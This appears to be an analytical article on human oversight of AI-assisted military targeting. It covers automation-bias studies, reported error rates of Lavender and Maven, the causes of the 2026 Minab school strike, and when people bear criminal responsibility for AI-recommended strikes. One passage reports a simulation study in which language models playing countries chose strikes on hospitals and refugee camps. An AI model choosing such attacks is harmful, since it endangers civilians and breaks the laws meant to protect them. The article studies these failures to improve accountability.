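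Holbrook and colleagues stress that they were not modelling real military procedures, and few analysts have to identify a target from memory after seeing it for less than a second. Their study and the cadet study also measured different things, but the contrast is still useful. Cadets with a guide in front of them rarely gave in to bad advice, while Holbrook's participants had only their memories and the robot's advice to rely on. An officer who sees a label without the underlying image is in a position closer to that of Holbrook's participants.

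The experiment by Smith and colleagues most resembles real work. Thirty-six active-duty American service members, all trained for the task, searched sonar images of the seabed for threats. In most sessions, software circled likely targets, with error rates similar to those of systems in the field. Participants accepted between 21% and 27% of its false cues and rejected between 17% and 22% of its correct ones. They found 79.4% of the main targets with the software and 78.7% without it, so it gave them no measurable benefit. After about 24 hours awake, they found as many targets as before, but their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. Commanders should therefore be careful about relying on a tired analyst's confidence.

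### How far the results carry over to operations

Reviewers in a planned campaign may have hours to decide, a second source, a lawyer and colleagues who know the area. The student participants had seven seconds and none of this help, so reviewers who do have it should catch more errors.

Other differences make real review harder. The aircraft experiments gave wrong advice about half the time, which would put people on guard. In a working system, errors may be much rarer, and Smith and colleagues note that people tend to stop searching too soon when what they are looking for is rare. An analyst who has just approved 200 sound nominations may find it hard to examine the next one carefully. The evidence needed to catch an error may also be missing. The cadets could see the aircraft's wings, but even an attentive officer cannot tell that a building has become a school if the only picture on file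 is ten years old.

The experiments also test individuals, whereas military staff work under orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if senior officers write standard procedures that require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those officers. A sceptical analyst can do little if the unit's rules require them to approve every nomination above a certain score. The laboratory results can help an army decide what to give its reviewers, but they can't predict how many errors those reviewers will catch, which the army would have to measure itself.

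### A hypothetical list of 1,000 nominations

Suppose an AI system nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. At 20 seconds per target, one person could review them all in about 5.6 hours, less than a shift, but at 30 minutes per target the review would take 500 hours, or a day's work for 63 people on eight-hour shifts.

The table shows how many wrong targets get through at different catch rates. The last column assumes that reviewers approve every correct nomination.

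| Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10.0% |
| 25% | 75 | 7.7% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 75% | 25 | 2.7% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |

Suppose the 20-second check catches a quarter of the errors and the 30-minute check catches three-quarters. The slower review then prevents 50 more wrongful attacks and takes about 494 more hours, or roughly ten hours per attack prevented. An army able to wait could hardly argue that it can't spare the time. But the extra time helps only if reviewers can use it to look at something new. If they spend half an hour looking at the same image and label, they may catch hardly any more errors than in 20 seconds.

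Real reviewers also reject correct nominations. If they performed about as well as the sonar operators, catching 75 of the 100 errors but also rejecting a fifth of the 900 correct nominations, they would approve 25 wrong targets and 720 right ones. The army would lose the other 180 valid targets, at least until someone looked at them again. People could die if one of those targets was a launcher about to fire on a town, but the army could lose fewer valid targets by sending doubtful cases for a second review.

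### What is known about real systems

In 2024, *+972 Magazine*'s sources alleged that officers using Israel's Lavender system often spent about 20 seconds on a target, and that the army had approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding it about 90% accurate. If that sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked were wrongly identified. The Israeli military has replied that analysts must verify each target independently.

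Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders can't determine how long the reviews took. But if commanders knowingly accepted a 10% error rate, the problem began with their policy, and more diligent analysts would have solved only part of it.

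The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are old, and its current algorithms may be far better. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in early 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and less than 30% of the time in snow. These figures don't measure how often Maven mistook other objects, such as tractors, for tanks.

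Other evidence comes from civilian casualty counts. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. It also reports that the share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

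The greater number of strikes can explain most of the extra deaths. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths and leaves 19 unexplained. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could also be chance. At the earlier rate, about 22 of the 153 later strikes would have harmed civilians, and a little over 30 did. With samples this small, that gap is not strong evidence of a real change.

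Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also loosened the rules of engagement by declaring part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where commanders no longer needed near certainty that a strike would spare civilians. This could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. A fairer test would compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi is right that the data contain no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but they don't show that it increased harm either.

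On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, had promised that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). Both claims could be true, because a person can make every final decision and still miss most of the errors. Some observers already saw this danger in the strike on the school in Minab, among them a Ukrainian drone developer whom Livingstone (2026) cites in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

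### What errors might language models introduce?

People who review a language model's recommendations may have to catch different mistakes from those of a system that mislabels a lorry. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three older models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played six fictional countries over 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a menu of 30. The menu included negotiation, strikes on military bases, and strikes on plainly civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

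All three models sometimes attacked civilian targets. Gemini 2.5 did so at least once in 16.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7%. Each simulation could contain up to 252 actions. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also chose more harmful strikes as the crises went on. The average expected death toll for a strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

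No human reviewed these choices, and Drinkall doesn't claim that they predict how a model adapted for military use would behave. The results do suggest that an army's legal risks depend on which model it uses.

An officer would probably notice a recommendation to bomb a refugee camp if the target were labeled as one. The models' strikes on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, would be harder to review, because a correct label doesn't settle whether such a strike is lawful. Each model averaged between 14 and 18 dual-use strikes per simulation, with no significant difference between models.

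### Could AI support reduce civilian harm?

People make terrible targeting mistakes without AI. Software could search recent images for signs of children at a supposed barracks, flag a record that nobody has updated for years, or find a time when a street is empty. According to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, AI could also, "in a perfect world", take over technical detail and give people more time for questions such as whether a strike complies with the law of war.

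The experiments partly support this hope. In the study by Hua and colleagues, people with an accurate system did much better than people working alone, but worse than the system alone would have done. The sonar operators gained nothing. Saving staff time also protects civilians only if the army spends that time on better checks. If it uses the time to approve more strikes, the total harm can rise even as each strike becomes safer. In Somalia, strikes more than doubled, so the average number of civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep the total from rising.

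An army could test whether its system helps by giving two groups of analysts the same amount of time to review the same past cases, for which investigators have since established the truth. Only one group would use the system. The army could then count the civilians each group wrongly nominated and the real targets it missed. To measure how well reviewers catch errors under normal conditions, it could slip known false nominations into their queue, with a safeguard to ensure that none leads to an attack. Airport security services test their baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

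To learn from actual strikes whether reviewers catch errors, investigators would need records of which strikes used AI, how long each review took, what the reviewers rejected and who was killed. They could then compare total deaths and deaths per strike for similar targets under the same rules. The United States has become less able to do this. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon has cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database, while developing an AI assistant to speed up that work.

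## What went wrong in the strike on the school in Minab?

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary US inquiry had found that American forces hit the school by mistake. They were attacking a Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, and their target data still labelled the school building as a military target.

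Public evidence supports the finding that the United States was responsible. It is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawk cruise missiles, and ProPublica reports that the open-source investigators at Bellingcat authenticated a video of one striking beside the school. President Trump said on March 7 that Iran was responsible, and by September the US had not publicly accepted responsibility. UN investigators consider the attack a war crime, according to heise online's *UN* (2026). Most public information about the strike's causes comes from unnamed officials describing an inquiry that the Pentagon had not published by mid-October.

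Counts of the dead differ. Airwars spent months checking names against public sources and identified 157 people, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger and 34 were adults, including 26 who worked at the school. It puts the total between 157 and 168, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The Associated Press (AP) reconstruction also gives 168 as Iranian state media's total. But Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives 168 as the state media figure for children alone, 45 more than Airwars has named, and adds 14 adults, for a total of 182. Iranian officials quoted by The New York Times in March put the toll at 175 or more. Airwars' figure is the most reliable minimum because it has a name for each death, although its researchers could not visit the site.

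### How the old entry survived

Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school building and the naval base inside one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times found that nearby watchtowers had also disappeared, and that the site had gained a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

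An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not linked to MIDB, the official database that the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its planned automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

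The analyst had the information seven years before the war, which left plenty of time to correct the official entry. It isn't public whether the analyst could change the entry or even knew it was wrong. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both databases, had the authority to correct it, but by March investigators had not established whether the agency had newer information about the site. The agency had focused on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and Iran's navy had not been a priority. When the war made the navy a leading target, planners needed some of the records that analysts had had the least reason to keep current.

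### The weeks before the strike

Shortly before the war, senior Pentagon officials pressed subordinates to supply targets quickly, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Staff couldn't update every target entry in time, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to American forces, and left many lower-priority entries unchanged. Meanwhile, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, planners reportedly added hundreds of new locations to the lists of potential targets.

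It made sense to start with the launchers, because they can move within hours. But a building's use can also change, and some of the entries that staff left alone were ten years old.

Both databases carried warnings that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. CNN's three sources said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes, and two of them gave "expediency" as the reason. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff used to develop targets.

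If this account is right, these commanders came closest to having everything they needed to stop the strike. They had the authority, and they knew the intelligence was old, even if they didn't know this entry described a school. They could also have made time, because the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. Commanders could have begun with targets that staff had updated and held back the others until someone had checked a recent picture of each. A picture from December 2025 appears to show a crowd playing in the schoolyard.

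The staff who developed the targets didn't know that the building was a school, an unnamed US official told the AP, and they had little time to find out. They were still responsible for checking the information they received. According to the New York Times, when the Defense Intelligence Agency's data are old, intelligence officers should verify the target with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite pictures. In March, investigators had not yet established why nobody had done so.

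Former military officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said reviewers would normally have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If they noticed something odd, they could ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images. It is unclear whether they did, or whether Central Command ordered target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

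The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence, the entrances and the painted walls were already there. A closer look at the old imagery might then have mattered more than a newer picture. A naval base might also have a fence and a football pitch, but they would have justified an internet search. Reuters found the school in a list of Iranian businesses.

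News of bombs falling on Tehran reached the school's teachers at about 9:40 on the morning of the attack, and they began phoning parents to come and collect their children. The teachers knew the building best by then, but they had no way to reach anyone who could call off the strike. The missile seems to have hit its intended target. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* concludes from the initial investigations that the school was itself the object of a precision strike, so more accurate weapons would not have saved it.

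### How accounts of AI's role changed

More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March about the use of AI in the Iran strikes. At the time, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed a common human failing in war. Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who compile target lists. They said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a "deliberate target" planners had selected in advance, probably from a list the US had built up over decades. Albergotti thought AI might have prevented the disaster by comparing satellite images or finding the school online.

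This account plausibly explains how the school got onto the list, but not why it stayed there while staff prepared the attack with Maven's help. In June, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he didn't know what part Claude had played.

In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that the causes included over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated images. Some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, according to ifeng's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report. US officials said some of these staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying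 flaws in the intelligence.

The March and September accounts are compatible. People may have put the school on the list years earlier, and misplaced trust in Maven may have helped keep it there. A user who believes the software flags old records will assume an unflagged record is current. This error of omission can happen even when the software makes no mistake, and Maven may have displayed the database entry exactly as it stood.

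Palantir's reply doesn't settle whether Maven's design contributed to the mistake. The company may never have promised to check the intelligence, and it couldn't have known everything American analysts had recorded about Minab. But someone decided how prominently Maven would show a record's age, and someone taught Central Command's staff what the software did and didn't check. The published accounts don't identify these people or describe the training.

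Bloomberg's report is harder to reconcile with CNN's. If the databases and the target-development platform already carried warnings, it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to supply them. Perhaps the warnings didn't carry over into Maven, or the commanders saw them and the analysts didn't. There may also have been warnings on so many Iranian entries that nobody could tell which ones mattered. Linking the systems would bring the warnings into Maven, but if nearly every target had one, reviewers would still have had no particular reason to look at the school.

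### An approval that could not catch the error

Admiral Brad Cooper has insisted that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. No published evidence contradicts him, and the approval may have involved real checks. Suppose an officer who was free to refuse compared the coordinates with the target file, confirmed that the file matched the database, and asked a lawyer whether a naval building was a lawful target. Each check would still have supported the strike, because the coordinates, the file and the legal advice all depended on one old database entry.

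The building had already been through several reviews, and more reviewers wouldn't necessarily have helped. If three people check a target against independent evidence and each catches half of the errors, only one error in eight gets past all of them, but if they all check it against the same false entry, they all miss the error, however careful they are. At least one reviewer needed to look at evidence other than that entry, such as a recent picture, a public map or the analyst's note from 2019.

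The no-strike list should have provided an independent check of this kind. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the AP that people there knew the list was out of date. Work on updating it stopped after Hegseth cut the office.

### Bad data, speed, staffing or system design?

Outdated data is the best-supported explanation, and nearly every account includes it. Military experts told Albergotti that the US would have removed the site from its target list if anyone had identified it as a school. But outdated data only explains why the target was wrong, not why nobody caught the mistake. Any database of this size contains old entries, and verification is supposed to find them before an attack.

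The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three Chinese citizens, shows that armies can make this error without modern AI. The CIA had worked from outdated maps, and military planners assumed that it had verified the site. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's staff were "spread thin".

The evidence that haste contributed comes mainly from CNN's unnamed sources. Their account is consistent with the number of targets that American forces struck on the first day, but the entry had been wrong for years when nobody was in a hurry. More time would have saved the school only if staff had used it to recheck fixed buildings. It is also not certain that AI caused the haste. If commanders had been able to strike only a tenth as many targets, they might have left the building for later, or still attacked it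 on the first day because Trump had made Iran's navy a priority.

Bloomberg also reported staffing cuts as a factor, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter. The cuts at the civilian protection office may have removed a late chance to catch the false entry, but they can't have created it, because it was years older. A Central Command spokesman denied reports that the command had only one person assigned to civilian protection but gave no further details, TribLIVE reports.

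Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, described a shortage of targeting staff that long predated the latest cuts. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, also looks further back than the cuts, comparing Minab with a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people.

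System design is the failure most clearly linked to a specific missed chance to catch the error. If the 2019 note had appeared beside the database entry, anyone who opened the file could have seen that the building was no longer military. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing problems with the database system. The design failure is easier to establish than over-reliance on Maven, because it doesn't depend on what particular officers expected the software to do.

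These explanations can all be true. Any one of a linked note, a current no-strike list or a commander who heeded the warnings might have saved the school, so there is no sound way to assign a percentage of the blame to AI. Comparing strikes made with and without Maven can't settle the question either. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, which leaves very few for comparison. Military records may not show which strikes used AI. A US military spokesperson told Airwars, when discussing a 2024 strike in the Middle East, that the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning.

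Investigators could still learn a great deal about this one strike from a log of who opened the file, which images they saw, whether a warning appeared and how long each review took. No such log is public. Cohen reports that Central Command allowed only a few officers to see what investigators had learned from interviews. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the in-depth review of imagery and intelligence that normally follows a major strike. A US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review.

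Until the findings are public, the unnamed officials' accounts deserve some caution, because their institutions have an interest in who or what gets blamed. Blaming human error protects a programme that the Pentagon is expanding, and if the blame falls on junior staff for trusting Maven, the commanders who reportedly ignored the warnings get less attention.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir has begun to emphasise civilian protection. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person. This check could well have identified the school in Minab. But if staff treat a target as verified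 because the software found no discrepancy, they could make the same mistake with a school that isn't on the map.

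## When is a person criminally responsible for a strike that an AI system recommended?

Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information about targets. If they sincerely believed the software would have warned them about the school in Minab, they may have helped to break the law of war without committing a crime. Rona (2026) notes in *The Iranian School Strike* that not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. To convict someone, a court needs proof of the conduct, such as an attack on civilians, and of the mental element, meaning what the accused knew and intended.

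An officer who orders a strike on a lorry knowing that it carries irrigation pipe acts intentionally. The officer acts recklessly if they see something that looks like pipe but approve the strike because another drone pass would take too long, unless there was a good reason to hurry. The officer is negligent if they never consider that the system's label "launcher" could be wrong, and a careful officer would have. The driver dies in all three cases, but a war crimes court might convict only the first officer, or the first two, depending on which law it applies.

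### Which attacks are war crimes?

Additional Protocol I lists certain violations as "grave breaches". Its member states must prosecute suspects or hand them over to another state for trial. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has its own list of crimes. The table gives the crimes most relevant to a strike on a mistaken target.

| Crime | Source | Mental element |
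|---|---|---|
| Making civilians the object of an attack that kills or seriously injures | Additional Protocol I, Article 85(3)(a) | Wilfully |
| Launching an indiscriminate attack that causes excessive civilian harm | Additional Protocol I, Article 85(3)(b) | Wilfully, and knowing the harm will be excessive |
| Launching an indiscriminate attack that harms civilians or civilian objects | Customary law, in the ICRC's study | Wilfully |
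| Directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects | Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(i) and (ii) | Intentionally |
| Directing an attack against a building dedicated to education that is not a military objective | Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(ix) | Intentionally |
| Launching an attack that causes clearly excessive civilian harm | Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(iv) | Intentionally, and knowing the harm will be clearly excessive |

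An attack is indiscriminate if, for example, the attacker doesn't direct it at a specific military objective. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so ICC prosecutors would have to show that the attacker meant to hit civilians or a civilian object, or knew that the harm would be clearly excessive. An officer who attacks a school believing it is a naval building doesn't mean to hit a school. An honest mistake of this kind is a defence if, because of it, the officer lacked the state of mind the crime requires.

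Failing to check a target is not on any of these lists. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, notes that a failure to take feasible precautions violates the law of war but is not a grave breach. A serious violation that is not a grave breach can still be a war crime if it breaks a rule that protects important values and has grave consequences for the victims. Killing more than 100 children in their school easily meets that test, so the dispute over Minab is mostly about the attackers' state of mind.

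### Does "wilfully" include recklessness?

The Protocol doesn't define "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary says that the word covers recklessness, which it describes as accepting that a result may happen without being certain that it will. Ordinary negligence is not enough. The ICRC's study of customary law takes the same view of war crimes in general.

Courts have mostly agreed. Kumar cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's 1998 judgment in the Delalić case, in which the tribunal accepted that judges could infer intention from "the taking of an excessive risk". In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, the tribunal held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. It also required prosecutors to show that no reasonable person could have believed the victims were combatants. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of a gunner who shells a town, taking a high and unjustifiable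 risk of killing civilians without wanting to kill any.

The threshold may still be high. William Fenrick, a former prosecutor at the tribunal, said in 2004 that "wilful" included "a high degree of recklessness", and Kumar acknowledges that scholars don't all agree that recklessness is enough. Almost every attack near a town risks civilian lives, but a recklessness standard would not make every commander who orders one a criminal. Recklessness covers only unjustified risks, and the law of war already allows some risks and forbids others. A commander who checks a launcher properly and accepts proportionate harm to people nearby is not reckless.

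The Rome Statute is stricter. Under Article 30, a person must normally act with "intent and knowledge". For a consequence such as a civilian's death, the accused must mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2007, ICC judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga suggested that knowingly accepting a risk could suffice. Later judges rejected this and required something close to certainty. Article 30 begins with "Unless otherwise provided", so the definition of a particular crime can lower the threshold. But the definitions of the crimes of attacking civilians and schools include the word "intentionally", which makes a lower threshold hard to defend for those crimes.

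Suppose an analyst tells the commander there is a 30% chance that the lorry is carrying pipe. The commander could wait an hour for a better picture but orders the strike now to keep to the schedule. Under the Protocol, as most international judges have read it, the commander could be guilty of wilfully attacking the driver. The ICC would probably acquit the commander, because a 30% chance of killing a civilian is far from certainty.

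American military lawyers also read "willfully" to mean only "deliberately." Kumar points out that this reading wouldn't protect an American from conviction under international law, though it matters a great deal if only American courts are likely to hold a trial. The broader reading makes more sense of the Protocol, because if only deliberate attacks counted, an officer who suspected that a building was a school would be legally safer not to check.

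### An analyst who trusts the system

Suppose the army's tests show that one in five of the system's nominations is wrong. An analyst who has never heard that figure sees the label "launcher" and approves the lorry as a target without opening the video. If it never occurred to the analyst that the label might be wrong, the analyst was negligent, but negligence is not enough for a war crime under the Protocol or the Rome Statute.

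Automation bias makes this defence believable, because an analyst who trusts a system may well be unaware of any danger. But research on the bias could also help the prosecution if the army had used it in training. An analyst who had recently been taught that the system confuses pipes with rockets would find it much harder to claim to have been unaware of the risk.

Marta Bo, who studies disruptive technologies and criminal law at the Asser Institute, argues that a gross failure to verify a target can also be evidence of the mental element, whether intent, knowledge or recklessness. She accepts that neglecting precautions is not itself a war crime. But she doubts that anyone could credibly deny that the people who prepared the Minab target at least knowingly accepted the risk, because the failure was so obvious and the outcome so easy to foresee.

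Bo's method is sound, because judges often infer what people knew from the information in front of them, but her conclusion about Minab goes too far. Someone who fails to foresee a result that any careful person would have foreseen is negligent, not reckless. Bo herself names over-reliance on AI recommendations and confirmation bias as known risks of decision support. The more strongly such biases affect analysts, the less a court can infer from a missed check that they noticed the danger and went ahead.

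It is safer to infer that someone knowingly took a risk when they had to act to avoid a check. Bo says that platforms like Maven let planners choose which datasets to use, and include functions that flag the age of data and prompt further verification. She regards failing to configure these properly as a violation of the duty to take precautions. Forgetting to turn on a warning might only be negligent, but turning it off because it kept interrupting the work is better evidence that the planner knew about old records and decided to take the risk.

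### An analyst who knows the error rate

A second analyst has read the test results and knows that the nomination has a one in five chance of being wrong, but approves the lorry as a target without looking at the video. If the lorry is parked overnight and checking the video takes two minutes, the analyst has no good reason to run that risk and is probably reckless.

Approving a strike despite a known error rate isn't always reckless, because every source of intelligence is sometimes wrong. If the lorry seems to be raising a missile towards a city and there is no time to check, approval may be justified despite a one in five chance of error. It may also be justified if an analyst has already compared the nomination with a recent picture and an independent source, because those checks reduce the risk for that lorry. A court would need to know what risk remained after the checks, how much another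 check would have reduced it, and what harm the delay would have caused.

A prosecutor at the ICC would also face the difficulty that an analyst can be practically certain to approve an attack on a civilian without knowing which approval it will be. The analyst thinks each nomination of a lorry is probably right. But if the analyst approves 50 nominations, each with an independent 80% chance of being correct, the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.8 to the power of 50, or about 1 in 70,000.

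It is unsettled whether this satisfies Article 30. A prosecutor could argue that the 50 approvals were a single course of conduct and that civilian deaths were bound to follow "in the ordinary course of events". The defence would reply that each strike is a separate attack, and that the crime requires the analyst to have meant that attack to hit a civilian. The defence's argument is stronger under the present wording, because a person who hopes that every target is a launcher doesn't intend to attack farmers. But this result is uncomfortable, because an analyst who follows this policy will predictably kill about ten civilians in 50 strikes if each wrong target is one person.

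Making criminal liability depend on awareness could also discourage armies from measuring how often their systems are wrong, because people who do not know the error rate do not consciously run the risk. The doctrine of deliberate ignorance partly addresses this problem, since judges can treat an officer who suspects a problem and avoids the test results as aware of the danger. The duty to take feasible precautions covers more cases, because an army that fails to test its system can violate that duty whatever its staff knew, but there may then be no individual to convict.

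### A commander who rules out checking

Suppose a commander gives ten reviewers 2,400 nominations to clear in an eight-hour shift, which allows two minutes for each. The unit's procedure requires a recent picture and a second source, and takes 20 minutes per nomination. The reviewers can therefore check only 240 nominations properly and must approve, reject or postpone the other 2,160 without following the procedure. If the commander also makes clear that they may not postpone any, the commander has in effect decided that most targets will go unchecked.

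This commander may be more culpable than the analysts. The commander chose the pace, knows how long a proper check takes and can probably see the system's error rate, while a reviewer with two minutes might not know how many errors are getting through. If the enemy is not forcing the pace, the commander has knowingly taken an unjustified risk with civilian lives and could be guilty under the Protocol. Prosecutors wouldn't need to show that the commander knew about the pipe lorry, but they would have to show that the order caused that particular death. The pace didn't cause it if reviewers would have made the same mistake with 20 minutes.

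Kumar cites a similar argument about institutions from the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, a former special counsel at the Defense Department, and the journalist Azmat Khan. They argue that "mistakes" in American strikes often result from identifiable, predictable failures in the system. If so, people at the top have more reason to foresee them than people at the bottom. Kumar suggests that Hegseth's cuts to civilian protection could be further evidence of recklessness in the Minab case. The cuts might show that senior officials had been warned about the danger, but convicting any of them would require evidence that they were aware of a serious risk of attacks like this one and that their decisions contributed to it.

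The Rome Statute allows ICC judges to convict someone who commits a crime through another person, even if that other person is innocent. Prosecutors could therefore argue that the commander committed the crime through reviewers who trusted what their screens showed. The case would again depend on Article 30, which would require prosecutors to show that the commander meant civilians to be attacked or was virtually certain that they would be.

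### When do commanders answer for their subordinates?

Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes they did not order. Prosecutors must show that subordinates under the commander's effective control committed a crime, and that the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent it, punish it or refer it for investigation. If analysts were deliberately approving attacks on farmers, a commander who ignored obvious signs of this could be convicted even without wanting the farmers killed.

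Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies a "should have known" standard to military commanders. This threshold is unusually low, because it lets the ICC convict a commander who was careless about a crime that subordinates had to commit with intent. Customary international law requires a little more. In the 2001 Delalić appeal, the judges held that a superior must have had some information that gave notice of possible crimes, and they refused to recognise a general duty to seek such information.

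*When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, says Article 28 requires a commander to have known of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. That test applies to civilian superiors, such as ministers, and not to military commanders, who are easier to convict than the analysis suggests. Its doubts about command responsibility for Minab are still justified, but for another reason.

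Command responsibility applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Suppose a commander receives weekly figures showing that reviewers approved 3,000 nominations in about 20 seconds each and rejected none, along with two reports of dead farm workers. The commander should have known that something was wrong. But if the reviewers honestly believed that the labels were reliable, they were at most negligent and committed no war crime that the commander could have prevented or punished. The software cannot count as the subordinate who committed the crime, because it has no mental state and is not a person whom a court could convict.

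Decision support can weaken command responsibility by making subordinates less culpable for their mistakes. Soldiers who shoot prisoners know what they are doing, and a court can examine what their general did about it. But if analysts approve a bad target because a trusted system recommended it, there may be no guilty subordinate, and prosecutors would then have to prove that the commander committed a crime personally, for example by setting the pace of target approvals.

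Even where subordinates have committed crimes, prosecutors must show that the commander could have done more. The ICC convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 for murders, rapes and looting by his militia in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges overturned the conviction in 2018, partly because they found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what he could do from another country. A commander who controls the number of targets and the time for each faces fewer such limits, and can postpone strikes, require a second source or stop using the system until someone has investigated the deaths.

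### What military offences can a court-martial use?

Armies can also punish carelessness as a breach of duty. To prove dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, prosecutors must show that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it, whether wilfully or through neglect. A Just Security article describes this as a more realistic charge for the Minab school strike than a war crime, because prosecutors don't have to show that anyone meant to hit a school.

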